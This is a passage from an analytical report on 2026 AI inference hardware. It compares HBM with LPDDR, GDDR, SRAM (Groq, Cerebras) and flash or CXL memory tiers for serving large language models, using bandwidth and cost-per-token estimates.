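Phones trail further behind. The investor Tunguz says that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matches GPT-4o, a leading model released 23 months earlier. His chart of the models' shrinking size uses HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, and a small model can match a large one on that test but still do worse at longer work. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk on running models locally, Osman (2026) forecasts that in about 18 months a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, one of 2026's large open models.

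The gap in everyday reliability may be larger than benchmarks show. When Tunguz used local models to run his coding and email agents, 20% to 29% of their tool calls (requests to other software) failed. One person's records are weak evidence, but even a 20% failure rate is a serious problem for an agent. If failures were independent, only about a tenth of ten-call tasks would finish without an error, and the agent would have to notice and repair the errors in the rest.

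The lag matters less for tasks that don't get harder over time. Once a phone can summarise an email well, that task no longer needs a data centre. People who want the strongest model available will keep using data centres however short the lag becomes. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* makes this point about leading AI systems, which are very expensive to run and far beyond what a laptop can handle.

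### Memory built for devices

Bandwidth is the main limit on phones, so memory companies are trying to raise it without HBM's size and heat. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Samsung presented LPDDR5X-PIM (processing-in-memory), a low-power memory with small computing units inside the chip. The units do simple arithmetic next to the stored data, so less of it has to cross the narrow link to the main processor. Samsung claims the memory can double processing speed and triple tokens per second compared with ordinary low-power memory (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026). If the tripling holds, the phone in the table would go from 57 to about 170 tokens per second.

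Ma and Patterson doubt that processing-in-memory (PIM) suits data-centre models, because software would have to split each model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to exchange data. They think PIM is more plausible on phones, which serve one user with a smaller model and a shorter context.

Another approach, Low Latency Wide DRAM, places memory close to the processor, as HBM does. Sohail reports a rumour that the Chinese phone makers Xiaomi and Huawei will adopt it in the second half of 2027, with 1.5 times the performance at half the power. The rumour comes from an account on the Chinese social network Weibo and includes no baseline for these figures. If the baseline is LPDDR5X, the phone's limit would rise to about 85 tokens per second. LPDDR6, which Qualcomm's new chip already supports, may bring much of that gain. According to a leak in Beebom's *Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen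 6, 8 Elite Gen 6 Pro Specifications*, the chip has 96 data lines, enough for about 75 tokens per second after overhead. The wide memory's main advantage might then be lower power use.

PieceMakers, a Taiwanese designer backed by the DRAM maker Nanya, plans to bond DRAM directly to the processor. It expects to ship this 3D-stacked memory in 2027 and for now relies on design fees for income, according to Downing (2026), *Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM*. These plans don't prove that the product will work, but if they succeed, they would add a supplier outside the three companies that dominate HBM.

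Sohail also mentions rumours that Huawei and Apple want a form of HBM in future phones, and says that Samsung is developing one. If they succeed, phones would compete with data centres for the companies and factories that make HBM.

### What the 2026 shortage did to devices

Consumer devices avoid HBM, but they still need DRAM, so the 2026 price rise affected them too. According to iClarified, Apple stopped offering the previous Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory as memory ran short. The new model will have a 512 GB version, but Apple doesn't expect to ship it until late October, a month after the versions with less memory.

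Prices have also risen. RedShark News (2026) lists the cheapest Mac Studio at $2,499, up from $1,999, with the same 36 GB of memory, and the cheapest version with an Ultra chip at $5,499, up from $3,999. Both models also have newer processors, so memory may not explain the whole increases.

Phone makers face the same pressure. tbreak reports that Qualcomm presents the new cache in its phone chips as a response to the shortage. Business Today's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 series is here* gives the cache size as 16 MB. That may reduce how often ordinary apps access main memory, but it is far too small to hold a language model's weights.

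Servers now compete with phones and laptops for LPDDR. Nvidia's Vera processor carries 1.5 TB of it, the same amount as 62 phones with 24 GB each.

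## Data-centre inference cards built on LPDDR and GDDR

Data centres can handle the size and heat that keep HBM out of phones and laptops, but several chip companies now sell or plan accelerators with LPDDR or GDDR as their main memory, which is cheaper and easier to package. How well these cards suit inference depends on the stage, because prefill needs little memory bandwidth and decode needs a great deal. TechInsights' *Q2 2026 Memory Technology Review* (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it describes an emerging division in which HBM serves training while GDDR and LPDDR serve inference and small devices.

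### Three designs

Qualcomm's *AI200* product page lists 768 GB of LPDDR per card, more than two and a half times the memory of a Rubin GPU. A rack holds 56 cards, delivers 414 TB/s and draws 140 kW, or about 7.4 TB/s and 2.5 kW per card. Qualcomm marks the card as active but publishes no price. NAND Research's *Qualcomm AI200 & AI250* reports that Qualcomm agreed in 2025 with HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, to deploy 200 MW of AI200 and its successor, starting in 2026.

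The bandwidth figure of 7.4 TB/s is surprisingly high. At LPDDR5X's top speed of 10.7 gigabits per second per data line, it would take about 5,500 lines, whereas Intel's rival card reportedly has 640. Qualcomm (2026) calls the bandwidth "effective" in a June press release without defining the term. The card may carry several processors, or the figure may count more than raw transfers from memory. The calculations below use 7.4 TB/s, which favours the AI200.

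Intel's Crescent Island card has up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X and draws 350 W, little enough for air cooling (GamerTech's *Intel Crescent Island* (2026)). TweakTown reports that Intel's own reference card has only 160 GB. TechSpot reports leaked specifications of 684 GB/s of bandwidth and 640 data lines at 10.7 gigabits per second each. Those lines would deliver 856 GB/s, so the lower figure may be based on slower memory chips. Intel planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026, with a full launch in 2027.

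Nvidia announced Rubin CPX in September 2025 as a chip for prefill alone. It had 60% of a Rubin GPU's computing speed but only about a tenth of its memory bandwidth, with 128 GB of GDDR7 running at 2 TB/s. Nvidia withdrew this version before selling it, but its published specifications show what a GDDR accelerator could do.

### Decoding on cheaper memory

The table compares all three cards with Rubin on the reference workload. The last column gives the highest total cost, as a share of a Rubin's, at which a card would match Rubin's cost per token.

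| Accelerator | Memory | Bandwidth | Cards needed | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, each card | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 288 GB HBM4 | 19.2 TB/s | 5 | 70 | 1,400 | 100% |
| AI200 | 768 GB LPDDR5X | 7.4 TB/s | 2 | 11 | 540 | 39% |
| Crescent Island | 480 GB LPDDR5X | 0.86 TB/s | 3 | 1.9 | 62 | 4% |
| Rubin CPX (2025 design) | 128 GB GDDR7 | 2 TB/s | 11 | 16 | 150 | 10% |

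These speeds are upper limits calculated from specifications, not measured. Two AI200s can hold a model that would need five Rubins, and their 11 tokens per second is faster than most people read but slow for a reasoning model. A 20,000-token answer would take 31 minutes on the AI200s, under 5 minutes on the Rubins and about 3 hours on Crescent Island.

A card's decode output is proportional to its bandwidth, so its break-even cost, as a fraction of Rubin's, equals its fraction of Rubin's bandwidth. Converting that to dollars requires a price for Rubin. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) estimates that Nvidia's fast links cost about $8,000 per GPU, just over 10% of the total cost of installing the GPU. That implies a little under $80,000 per Rubin, or about 45 cents of hardware per million tokens if the GPU decodes at its limit for four years.

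An AI200 therefore has to cost less than about $30,000, including its share of the rack. At $20,000 its hardware cost would be about 30 cents per million tokens, and at $40,000 about 60 cents. Crescent Island would have to cost less than about $3,500, or about $7 per gigabyte of memory if the processor cost nothing. That looks very hard after the DRAM price rises of 2026.

Patel and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Rubins draws about 190 kW, or 2.6 kW per GPU, close to the AI200's 2.5 kW. By these figures, an AI200 rack also uses about 2.5 times as much energy per token as a Rubin rack. If HUMAIN's 200 MW consisted entirely of AI200s, it would decode about as many tokens as 80 MW of Rubin racks.

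### Larger batches and slower service

Larger batches raise every card's output, but they don't close the gap. Going from 100 users to 1,000 raises V3's output per card by about 80% on both Rubin and the AI200.

Newer models make large LPDDR cards more practical. Serving V4.1-Flash to 1,000 users with 100,000 tokens of context each takes about 640 GB of memory, which fits on one AI200. Each user would get up to 11 tokens per second. V3 would need eleven AI200s for the same job. Using a single card also avoids the traffic between cards that slows MoE models. But three Rubins would give each user about 90 tokens per second, which is 2.6 times as many tokens per card as the AI200.

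Some customers don't need speed. In Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026), Nvidia vice-president Ian Buck counts offline inference (jobs with nobody waiting for the answer) as part of the high-volume AI market. A company summarising its archives overnight can accept 2 tokens per second per document, but it will still choose the hardware with the lowest cost per token. It will therefore choose LPDDR cards only if they undercut Rubin by the margins in the table.

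Buyers who want more speed can also use more cards than they need for capacity. Thirteen AI200s would match the bandwidth of five Rubins, but most of their memory would be empty, so the buyer would lose the advantage of cheap capacity.

### Why prefill suits GDDR

Patel and colleagues calculate that prefill with V3 takes 74 billion operations per input token, so a Rubin CPX could process at most about 268,000 tokens per second. The operation count equals two for each of V3's 37 billion active weights. It leaves out the work that grows with the length of the prompt, so real speeds would be lower.

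A prefill pass reads V3's 335 GB of 4-bit weights once. At 2 TB/s that takes 0.17 seconds, and in that time a CPX can process about 45,000 tokens. A 100,000-token prompt takes 0.37 seconds to compute, so the memory is busy for less than half the time. The model would need at least three cards, but this fraction stays the same when each card holds a slice of it. On a Rubin, the memory would be busy for about 8% of the time. Patel and colleagues estimate that this idle HBM costs $0.90 per GPU per hour.

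A CPX does arithmetic at 60% of a Rubin's rate, so it saves money on prefill if it costs less than 60% as much as a Rubin. To save money on decode, it would have to cost less than 10% as much. If it cost a quarter as much, each token would cost 42% as much as on a Rubin for prefill and 2.4 times as much for decode.

The CPX has less than half as much memory as Rubin, and GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM, so Patel and colleagues estimate that the CPX's memory costs a fifth as much as Rubin's. The chip also needs no silicon interposer, and it can use ordinary PCIe links because little data moves between cards during prefill. Operators can give each card a different group of layers and pass about 7 KB per token from one group to the next. The links could carry data for 18 million tokens per second, nearly 70 times as many as the chip can process.

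This works best with long, new prompts. An agent's requests usually continue a conversation whose KV cache is already stored, so only the latest few thousand tokens need prefill. With 2,000 new tokens per request, the system would have to combine more than 20 requests to keep a CPX's arithmetic units busy.

Cheaper prefill may not reduce total demand for HBM. Patel and colleagues expect it to lower the price of tokens and so increase use, which would require more decoding on HBM. Demand for HBM can also limit the supply of GDDR7. When Nvidia placed rush orders for GDDR7 for a card it planned to sell in China, Samsung took most of them because SK hynix and Micron had committed their wafers to other products, including HBM.

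### What became of Rubin CPX

Nvidia left CPX out of its main presentation at its GTC conference in March 2026 and promoted chips from Groq, an inference company whose technology it had licensed. Buck told reporters "we've pulled CPX" and said Nvidia wanted to concentrate on faster decoding that year. He still called CPX a good idea, but said that existing GPUs were sufficient for prefill and that Nvidia would consider it again for the next generation. Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap* that this meant Feynman, the generation planned for 2028. According to PC Gamer, the Korean publication The Elec wrote that the industry saw the project as "effectively cancelled".

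The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported around the start of September that Nvidia had restarted the Rubin CPX project with a different memory, HBM4. 李, in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, gives his figures as 168 GB of memory, computing speed close to a standard Rubin's and a maximum power of 2,300 W, with production starting in the first quarter of 2027. Hardwareluxx's *Rubin CPX soll nun doch Anfang 2027 kommen* (2026) gives 288 GB, but also lists 1.34 TB for eight cards, which is 168 GB each. The claim rests on Kuo's supply-chain research alone.

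Kuo links the larger memory to long contexts and the caches they produce. Bandwidth may be another reason. With GDDR7 at 2 TB/s, a chip as fast as Rubin would need about 75,000 input tokens in each pass to keep its arithmetic units busy, up from 45,000 for the original CPX.

If Kuo is right, the best-known plan to move part of a leading AI system's work off HBM no longer does so. He says Nvidia recommends one CPX for each Rubin. The pair would carry 456 GB of HBM4, only 21% less than two Rubins. With the GDDR7 version of the CPX, the pair would have carried half as much HBM as two Rubins.

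That matters more because HBM4 is scarce. 聯合新聞網's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* reports industry talk that the shortage has delayed high-volume shipments of Nvidia's Rubin systems from the end of 2026 to the first half of 2027. Buyers who cannot get Rubin systems may accept an AI200 at a price they would otherwise reject.

### The limits on bandwidth, and stacked GDDR

Space along the processor's edge also limits the memory bandwidth of these cards. Rubin's eight HBM stacks use 16,384 data lines, while the CPX design has 512. Each GDDR7 line runs more than three times as fast, but matching Rubin's bandwidth would take about 4,800 of them, or 150 memory chips around one processor. LPDDR5X would need more than 14,000 lines. Designers therefore have to add processors to get more bandwidth.

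The extra energy these memories need matters less. By Ma and Patterson's figures, reading the 13.7 GB for one token of the reference workload takes about 0.33 joules from HBM4 and 0.81 joules from LPDDR5. GDDR7 probably falls in between. Patel and colleagues estimate that the CPX chip draws 800 W and the whole module 880 W, so the memory would use at most about 80 W at full speed, or 0.55 joules per token. The AI200 uses about 2.7 joules more per token than Rubin, and memory explains only a small part of that. Most of it comes from running the rest of the rack for longer to produce each token.

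Links between cards also limit decode. Patel and colleagues estimate that routing tokens to their experts in every layer takes roughly 488 times as much communication as passing them from one group of layers to the next. The CPX's PCIe links carry about 1 terabit per second in each direction, compared with 14.4 for Rubin's NVLink. Ma and Patterson add that delay matters more than bandwidth in decode because the messages are many and small. They also note that the delay grows with the size of the system.

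Qualcomm plans to get around the limit that a chip's edge places on memory bandwidth by bonding processing logic and memory into one 3D stack. It says the AI250, the first card to use this design, will reach 133 TB/s, 18 times the AI200's figure, and that samples will arrive in mid-2027. If the card reaches that bandwidth and costs about as much as an AI200, it would decode more cheaply than Rubin. Qualcomm describes these figures as design targets, and customers have yet to test them.

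Micron is reportedly working on higher memory capacity instead. It wants to stack about four layers of GDDR, according to HotHardware's *Micron May Stack GDDR Like HBM*, which cites the Korean outlet ETNews. The company planned to begin process tests in the second half of 2026, and prototypes could follow in 2027. Heat and power consumption are the main technical obstacles.

Stacking memory chips would not by itself speed up the reference workload. If each stack kept the data lines of a single chip, a CPX-like card would have 512 GB of memory but still only 2 TB/s of bandwidth. The workload would fit on three cards instead of eleven, but each user would get about 4 tokens per second instead of 16, and output per card would not change.

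Stacked GDDR would suit a large MoE model with very few users. Two of the larger cards could run V3 for one person with 100,000 tokens of context at up to about 90 tokens per second. The original CPX design would need six cards just to have enough memory.

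## Nvidia's Groq racks and Cerebras: decoding from on-chip SRAM

Chips that rely on SRAM decode extremely fast but hold very little data, whereas LPDDR cards hold large models cheaply but decode them slowly. Nvidia sells racks of SRAM chips that use Groq's technology, and the American company Cerebras makes single chips the size of a dinner plate. These machines could in principle replace a lot of HBM, because decode is the work that depends on it most.

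### Decoding without outside memory

Nvidia says its Groq 3 chip, which it calls a language processing unit (LPU), has 500 MB of SRAM and reads it at 150 TB/s. That speed is nearly twice the minimum Hashrate Index gives. The chip can read its whole memory 300,000 times a second, compared with 67 times for a Rubin GPU.

Its arithmetic speed also suits decode. Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) lists 1.23 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 8 for each byte the chip can read. With 8-bit weights, decode does two operations per byte for each user, so a batch of roughly four users is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, compared with hundreds on an H100.

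A large model's weights have to be spread over hundreds of chips. If each chip handled a few layers and passed the result on, adding chips would not speed up a single user's answer. A model with 31 billion parameters at 8 bits needs 31 GB of reads per token, which takes 0.2 milliseconds at 150 TB/s however many chips are in the chain. To go faster, several chips have to work on the same layer at once and combine their results.

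On an ordinary network, choosing a link and getting the receiver ready can take longer than sending such small results. Groq's compiler, the program that turns a model into instructions for the chips, avoids this delay by planning the whole computation in advance, down to the clock cycle. Each chip sends its data over a known link at a known time, and the next chip uses it as it arrives. Chips exchange data in units of 320 bytes, so they can start sending a result before they finish computing it.

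A fixed schedule needs memory reads that always take the same time, which SRAM provides and DRAM does not. An LPU system that does all the decoding itself therefore keeps the weights and the KV cache in SRAM and reads no outside memory.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, tested one of these systems on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google that uses all its weights for every token. Nvidia reports a median of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000, so the longer context did not slow the system down. A Rubin GPU reading 31 GB per token could generate at most about 620 tokens per second for a single user. Nvidia ran the LPU system in its own data centre, and the test doesn't show how it performs under a normal customer load.

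Nvidia also ran a coding benchmark itself and measured a median of 4,767 tokens per second, with a fifth of the tasks above 5,500. The chips' timing is fixed, so this variation suggests that the system predicted several tokens ahead and that the predictions were correct more often on some tasks than on others.

### One rack holds less than one GPU

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack contains 256 LPUs. The table compares it with a Rubin GPU and with Nvidia's rack of 72 Rubins.

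| | Groq 3 LPX rack | One Rubin GPU | Rack of 72 Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB SRAM | 288 GB HBM4 | 20.7 TB HBM4 |
| Bandwidth | about 40 PB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 1.4 PB/s |
| Full reads per second | about 300,000 | 67 | 67 |
| Needed to hold DeepSeek-V3's weights | 6 racks | 3 GPUs | part of one rack |

The Groq rack has about 2,000 times the bandwidth of one Rubin but less than half its memory. V3's 671 GB of weights would fill 5.2 racks, so an operator needs six, with 1,536 chips. The whole reference workload, including the caches of its 100 users, needs eleven racks.

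Four-bit weights would cut the six racks to three, but the current LPU does not support Nvidia's 4-bit number format. Its planned successor, the LP35, will.

### How Nvidia divides the work

Groq's earlier chip had only 230 MB of SRAM, so even medium-sized models needed many chips, according to morethanmoore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and hired its founders. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026) describes the licence as non-exclusive and the deal as reportedly worth $20 billion. To make up for the limited memory, Nvidia pairs the Groq racks with Rubin GPUs, and it describes three ways of doing so. The last two columns apply them to the reference workload.

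| Arrangement | Stored in the Groq racks | Rubin GPUs' part in decode | Groq racks | Rubins for decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq racks do all the decoding | Weights and KV cache | None | 11 | 0 |
| Both work on every layer | Experts | Store and read the KV cache | 6 | 3 |
| Groq racks guess ahead | A small draft model | Run the main model and check the guesses | 1 at most | 5 |

In all three, Rubin GPUs do the prefill, which requires a full copy of the weights in HBM.

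Nvidia's main proposal for very large models is the second arrangement. For each token, the GPUs perform attention, the step that reads the KV cache, while the LPUs run the experts. They exchange intermediate results at every layer where the model attends to its full context. Three Rubins can hold the 703 GB of caches but can read them only 82 times a second, so users would get little more than the 70 tokens per second that five Rubins provide alone.

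Faster service needs more GPUs. Nvidia often uses 400 tokens per second per user as its example of a premium service. At that speed, the reference workload needs 29 Rubins without Groq racks. With the six Groq racks it still needs 15, because the GPUs have to read the caches 400 times a second. The racks replace the bandwidth of 14 Rubins, and adding users doesn't increase that number, because each step reads the weights only once for the whole batch.

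Models with small caches gain more from running their experts on Groq racks. Serving 100 users of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at 400 tokens per second takes about ten Rubins, but if Groq racks run the experts, one Rubin is enough to read the caches. Compressing caches therefore makes it easier to move decode off HBM.

### Huang's 25% and what has shipped

At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang told customers that he would add Groq to "maybe 25%" of a data centre with a lot of coding and other high-value work, and use only Vera Rubin, Nvidia's standard GPU platform, for the rest (NVIDIA, 2026). He recommended Vera Rubin alone for customers whose work is mostly high-throughput.

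Huang was recommending a product his company sells, and he gave no measurements to support the 25% share. His wording is also ambiguous, because adding Groq to a quarter of a data centre could mean placing Groq racks next to Rubin racks in that quarter. The Groq racks would then draw well under 25% of the total power. *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports a narrower version, in which a quarter of the capacity allocated to coding would use Groq chips.

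Few of the racks appear to be in service so far. Nvidia announced full production on 24 August 2026 and named Nebius as the first AI cloud to adopt them (NVIDIA). Avcıoğlu reports the Nebius racks should start operating later in the year. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has also said it will deploy the chips, alongside more than a million Nvidia GPUs.

Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It is unclear how much of that, if any, came from Groq racks. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* says the larger test will be how well the racks are used, which models they can run and whether they pay off at production scale.

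### Cerebras

Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and uses it as one processor, so data can cross it without leaving the silicon. Its 2024 processor, the WSE-3, has 44 GB of SRAM, according to the company. Storing V3's weights would take 16 of these wafers, and the full reference workload would take 32.

Independent evidence of Cerebras's speed is indirect. Nvidia says its Groq rack was four times as fast as the nearest alternative in the Artificial Analysis test but doesn't name the rival. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) tentatively identifies it as Cerebras's CS-3, the system built around the WSE-3. If so, the CS-3 produced roughly 850 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B. The comparison may overstate Nvidia's lead, because a public service shares its hardware among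 customers and Cerebras has a newer system, the CS-4.

OpenAI is a much larger customer for Cerebras's fast inference than Nebius. Cerebras's agreement to provide it with computing power is worth $20 billion over several years, according to CNA's *Cerebras lifts annual sales forecast on strong AI-linked demand, shares surge* (2026). The agreement accounts for much of the $26.1 billion of contracted work that Cerebras had yet to deliver on 30 September.

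Delivery has barely begun. Cerebras's cloud and services revenue, which includes the OpenAI work, was $144.9 million in the third quarter. At that rate, earning $20 billion would take more than 30 years. *Cerebras Quartalszahlen*, a German investor report, says the company is behind schedule on the contract because it lacks data centres.

In August, OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, a faster service tier for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, but Cerebras does not have the capacity for a broad rollout (CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026)). Cerebras has contracted about 700 MW of data-centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027, and Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* (2026) reports that some of it should start operating in December. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026) adds that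 Cerebras expects its revenue to triple in 2027.

Even then, it would be small beside Nvidia. Cerebras's third-quarter revenue of $231 million was about 0.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in nearly the same three months.

Cerebras has also begun to use HBM indirectly. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, says its cloud now processes prompts on AMD GPUs, whose main memory is HBM. Zacks reports that Cerebras expects the combination to produce up to five times as many tokens per megawatt. Cerebras and Nvidia therefore both use GPUs for prefill and SRAM for at least part of decode.

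### Have models outgrown SRAM?

Ma and Patterson argue that "SRAM-only solutions are insufficient". Cerebras and Groq designed their chips about a decade ago, when avoiding DRAM and HBM looked plausible. Large language models then outgrew the chips' SRAM, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

The new Groq racks fit this account. Each of a rack's 32 trays can carry up to 384 GB of DRAM, for a total of about 12 TB, or 96 times the rack's SRAM. This DRAM could store the caches of paused conversations, but reading from it during decode would be slow and disrupt the fixed schedule. Huang said limited memory had kept Groq out of the mainstream.

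SRAM can, however, serve a mid-sized model with a long context to a few users. At 8 bits, Gemma 4 31B's weights take up a quarter of a Groq rack's SRAM, which leaves 97 GB for caches. If Gemma's cache were as large per token as Llama 3 70B's, each user would need 33 GB, and three users would fill the rack.

Larger models can run from SRAM too, but they need far more chips than they would with HBM. Holding V4.1-Flash and the caches of 1,000 users would take six Groq racks, or 1,536 chips, compared with three Rubins. OpenAI's preview of Ultrafast suggests that Cerebras hardware can serve a leading model, though OpenAI has not published the model's size. Ma and Patterson are right that SRAM can't replace HBM as the general memory for large models. Whether it can take over the most speed-sensitive part of decode depends more on what customers will pay.

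### What a fast token costs

Generating tokens faster for each user costs more on any hardware, because it requires smaller batches. Five Rubins serving 100 users of V3 produce up to 7,000 tokens per second in total. With a single user, they could read memory fast enough for about 2,200, but Zhao and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's fastest links would limit them to about 1,200. Each token would then take almost six times as much hardware time, raising the hardware cost from about 45 cents to $2.60 per million tokens at the earlier estimate of Rubin's price.

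SRAM racks decode faster for each user but produce fewer tokens in total. At the Hot Chips conference in August, Nvidia said that one Groq rack decodes 11,000 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, according to ServeTheHome. At the speed Artificial Analysis measured, that is enough for about three users. Again assuming 33 GB of cache per user, a rack of 72 Rubins could serve about 500 users at up to 74 tokens per second each, or 37,000 tokens per second in total. If the two racks cost the same to buy and run, a token from the Groq rack would have to sell for more than three times as much, before counting the GPUs that do its prefill.

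ServeTheHome reports that, by Nvidia's account, moving more work to LPUs raises the speed for each user by up to five times at the fast end but lowers total output per watt. GPUs remain more efficient when customers can wait.

Huang presented possible prices of $3, $6, $45 and $150 per million tokens for progressively better service. Raising the price from $6 to $45 would more than cover the extra cost in the Gemma example. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin can earn up to five times as much revenue per megawatt as its previous generation, and up to ten times with Groq racks added. If the second figure assumes that Groq racks use 25% of the power, they would have to earn five times as much per megawatt as the rest. Most of the extra revenue therefore depends on customers accepting the higher prices.

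Some customers would probably pay the higher price. Suppose a coding assistant generates 5,000 tokens at each step. Nvidia says popular tools run at about 60 tokens per second, so the step takes 83 seconds. At 500 tokens per second, the speed Nvidia links to the $45 price according to CRN, it takes 10. The faster step costs 19.5 cents more than it would at $6 per million tokens, or about $10 per hour of waiting saved. That is cheap if a programmer is sitting at the screen, but the time saved is worth little if an agent is working overnight. Faster tokens also help less when the agent spends much of its time on other things. If each step includes 20 seconds of running tests, the whole step shrinks from 103 seconds to 30, so the work goes 3.4 times as fast even though the tokens arrive more than eight times as fast.

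### SRAM uses logic wafers

A buyer who replaces HBM with SRAM needs fewer memory wafers but many more logic wafers, the kind used for processors. Ma and Patterson say Groq's and Cerebras's designs use the largest chips that manufacturing equipment can print. About 60 chips of that size fit on a wafer, so if Groq 3 chips are that large, a wafer of them would hold about 30 GB. A Cerebras WSE-3 wafer holds 44 GB. Each wafer therefore stores about as much as one 36 GB HBM4 stack, and a single Rubin has eight of those stacks.

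Samsung makes the Groq chips on its 4-nanometre process and has raised output from about 9,000 wafers to 15,000, according to Tom's Hardware, which doesn't specify the period. At 60 chips per wafer with no defects, 15,000 wafers would yield 900,000 chips, or about 3,500 racks. They would have as much bandwidth as 7 million Rubins but only as much memory as 1,600, or about 22 racks of GPUs. Smaller chips would improve the total, but SRAM could not come close to replacing HBM's capacity at this scale.

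Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs and Cerebras's wafers, so Cerebras competes with GPU makers for production capacity. The chips in Groq racks don't need TSMC's capacity because Samsung makes them, but Nvidia then pays one of the three HBM makers for them.

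## Flash, CXL and CPU memory as a second tier beside HBM

Groq racks take over the data that a chip reads most often. Designers can also keep HBM for the data that every step needs and move the rest to a larger, slower memory nearby. The KV caches of paused conversations suit this slower memory because the chip doesn't read them until the user or agent comes back. Model weights may suit it too, since they never change while a model is in service. DeepSeek already keeps its Engram lookup table in ordinary server memory for similar reasons.

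### Paused conversations

An AI agent spends much of its time waiting for tests, searches or a person. Meanwhile the system must either store the agent's cache or rerun prefill on the whole conversation later. Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers can copy caches to the LPDDR5X attached to Vera, the server's CPU, and copy them back over Nvidia's fast links when needed, according to HotHardware's *AMD MI455X Could Combine HBM4 And LPDDR For Massive AI Memory Capacity*. AMD may have a similar plan. HotHardware spotted what look like LPDDR packages beside the MI455X in an AMD video, but calls its conclusions mostly speculation.

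CXL is a standard link that lets processors use memory outside their own server board. It runs over PCIe wiring, which carries about 63 GB/s each way on a current 16-lane connection. An operator could use it to attach ordinary DDR5 or fast flash. Kioxia, a Japanese flash maker, plans to offer flash over CXL as an alternative to DRAM, with less than a tenth of the usual read delay, according to ServerNews' *SanDisk сделала ставку на HBF, но выпускать её пока негде*. Kioxia has also shown a prototype flash module for use outside GPU servers.

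The table applies these speeds to the reference workload, where each user's cache takes 7 GB.

| Memory | Capacity | Read speed | Time to restore one cache | Paused users it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5X on one Vera | 1.5 TB | 1,200 GB/s | 0.006 s | about 210 |
| DDR5 over one CXL link (16 modules) | 1 TB | 63 GB/s | 0.11 s | about 140 |
| Kioxia's prototype flash module | 5 TB | 64 GB/s | 0.11 s | about 710 |
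| One data-centre SSD | 3.2 TB | 14 GB/s | 0.5 s | about 450 |

The times are calculated from link speeds alone, and real transfers take longer because of software and other traffic. A Rubin running at its peak would recompute the same cache in about 0.22 seconds, faster than a single SSD could load it, but loading from the SSD leaves the GPU free to serve other users.

Suppose 400 people use the reference model but only 100 are generating text at any moment. Keeping all 400 caches in HBM would take 13 Rubins. Moving the 300 paused caches to CPU memory reduces that to five Rubins, and the paused caches' 2.1 TB fits on two Veras. If each answer is 2,000 tokens long, the system restores 3.5 caches a second, which uses about 2% of one Vera's bandwidth.

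The saving of eight GPUs comes from a comparison favorable to the second tier. An operator without one would probably discard paused caches and recompute them, which would take about 80% of one Rubin GPU's time at peak speed. The active caches have to stay in HBM, because reading them 70 times a second takes 49 TB/s, the bandwidth of about 41 Vera CPUs.

An SSD tier saved DeepSeek nearly 1,000 GPUs, when its fleet had about 1,800. DeepSeek stores finished contexts on disk, and on one day that it described in 2025, 342 billion of its 608 billion input tokens (56%) were already in this cache. *FlashAccel* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 764 GPUs were doing prefill. At the same rate per GPU, processing every input token would have taken about 1,750.

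That saving depends on how often users return to the same text. Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *HBF Sucks?*, replayed four two-hour records of traffic from Alibaba's AI service in a simulator and found that 38% to 53% of input tokens hit a stored cache. Most reuse comes within minutes, but some contexts are reused only after tens of minutes, when a small cache would have dropped them.

### High-bandwidth flash

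SSDs and CXL are much too slow to supply weights during decode. High-bandwidth flash (HBF), which stacks flash dies beside the processor as HBM stacks DRAM dies, is meant to be fast enough. Ma and Patterson give its target as 512 GB and 1.6 TB/s per stack, about ten times the capacity of an HBM4 stack at the same read speed.

Flash is still much slower than that. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park et al., 2026) reports that Samsung's and Kioxia's low-latency flash reads at 87 and 262 GB/s, respectively, with 16 dies.

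HBF's longer delay is also a problem. *SlipStream* (Saxena, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a GPU waits about 20 microseconds for data from HBF, compared with 1 microsecond for HBM. To receive 2 TB/s from HBF, the GPU must therefore have 40 MB of requests under way at all times (2 TB/s × 20 microseconds), 20 times as much as with HBM. Current GPUs can't track that many requests. In simulation, reading weights from flash on demand made models up to 12.8 times slower.

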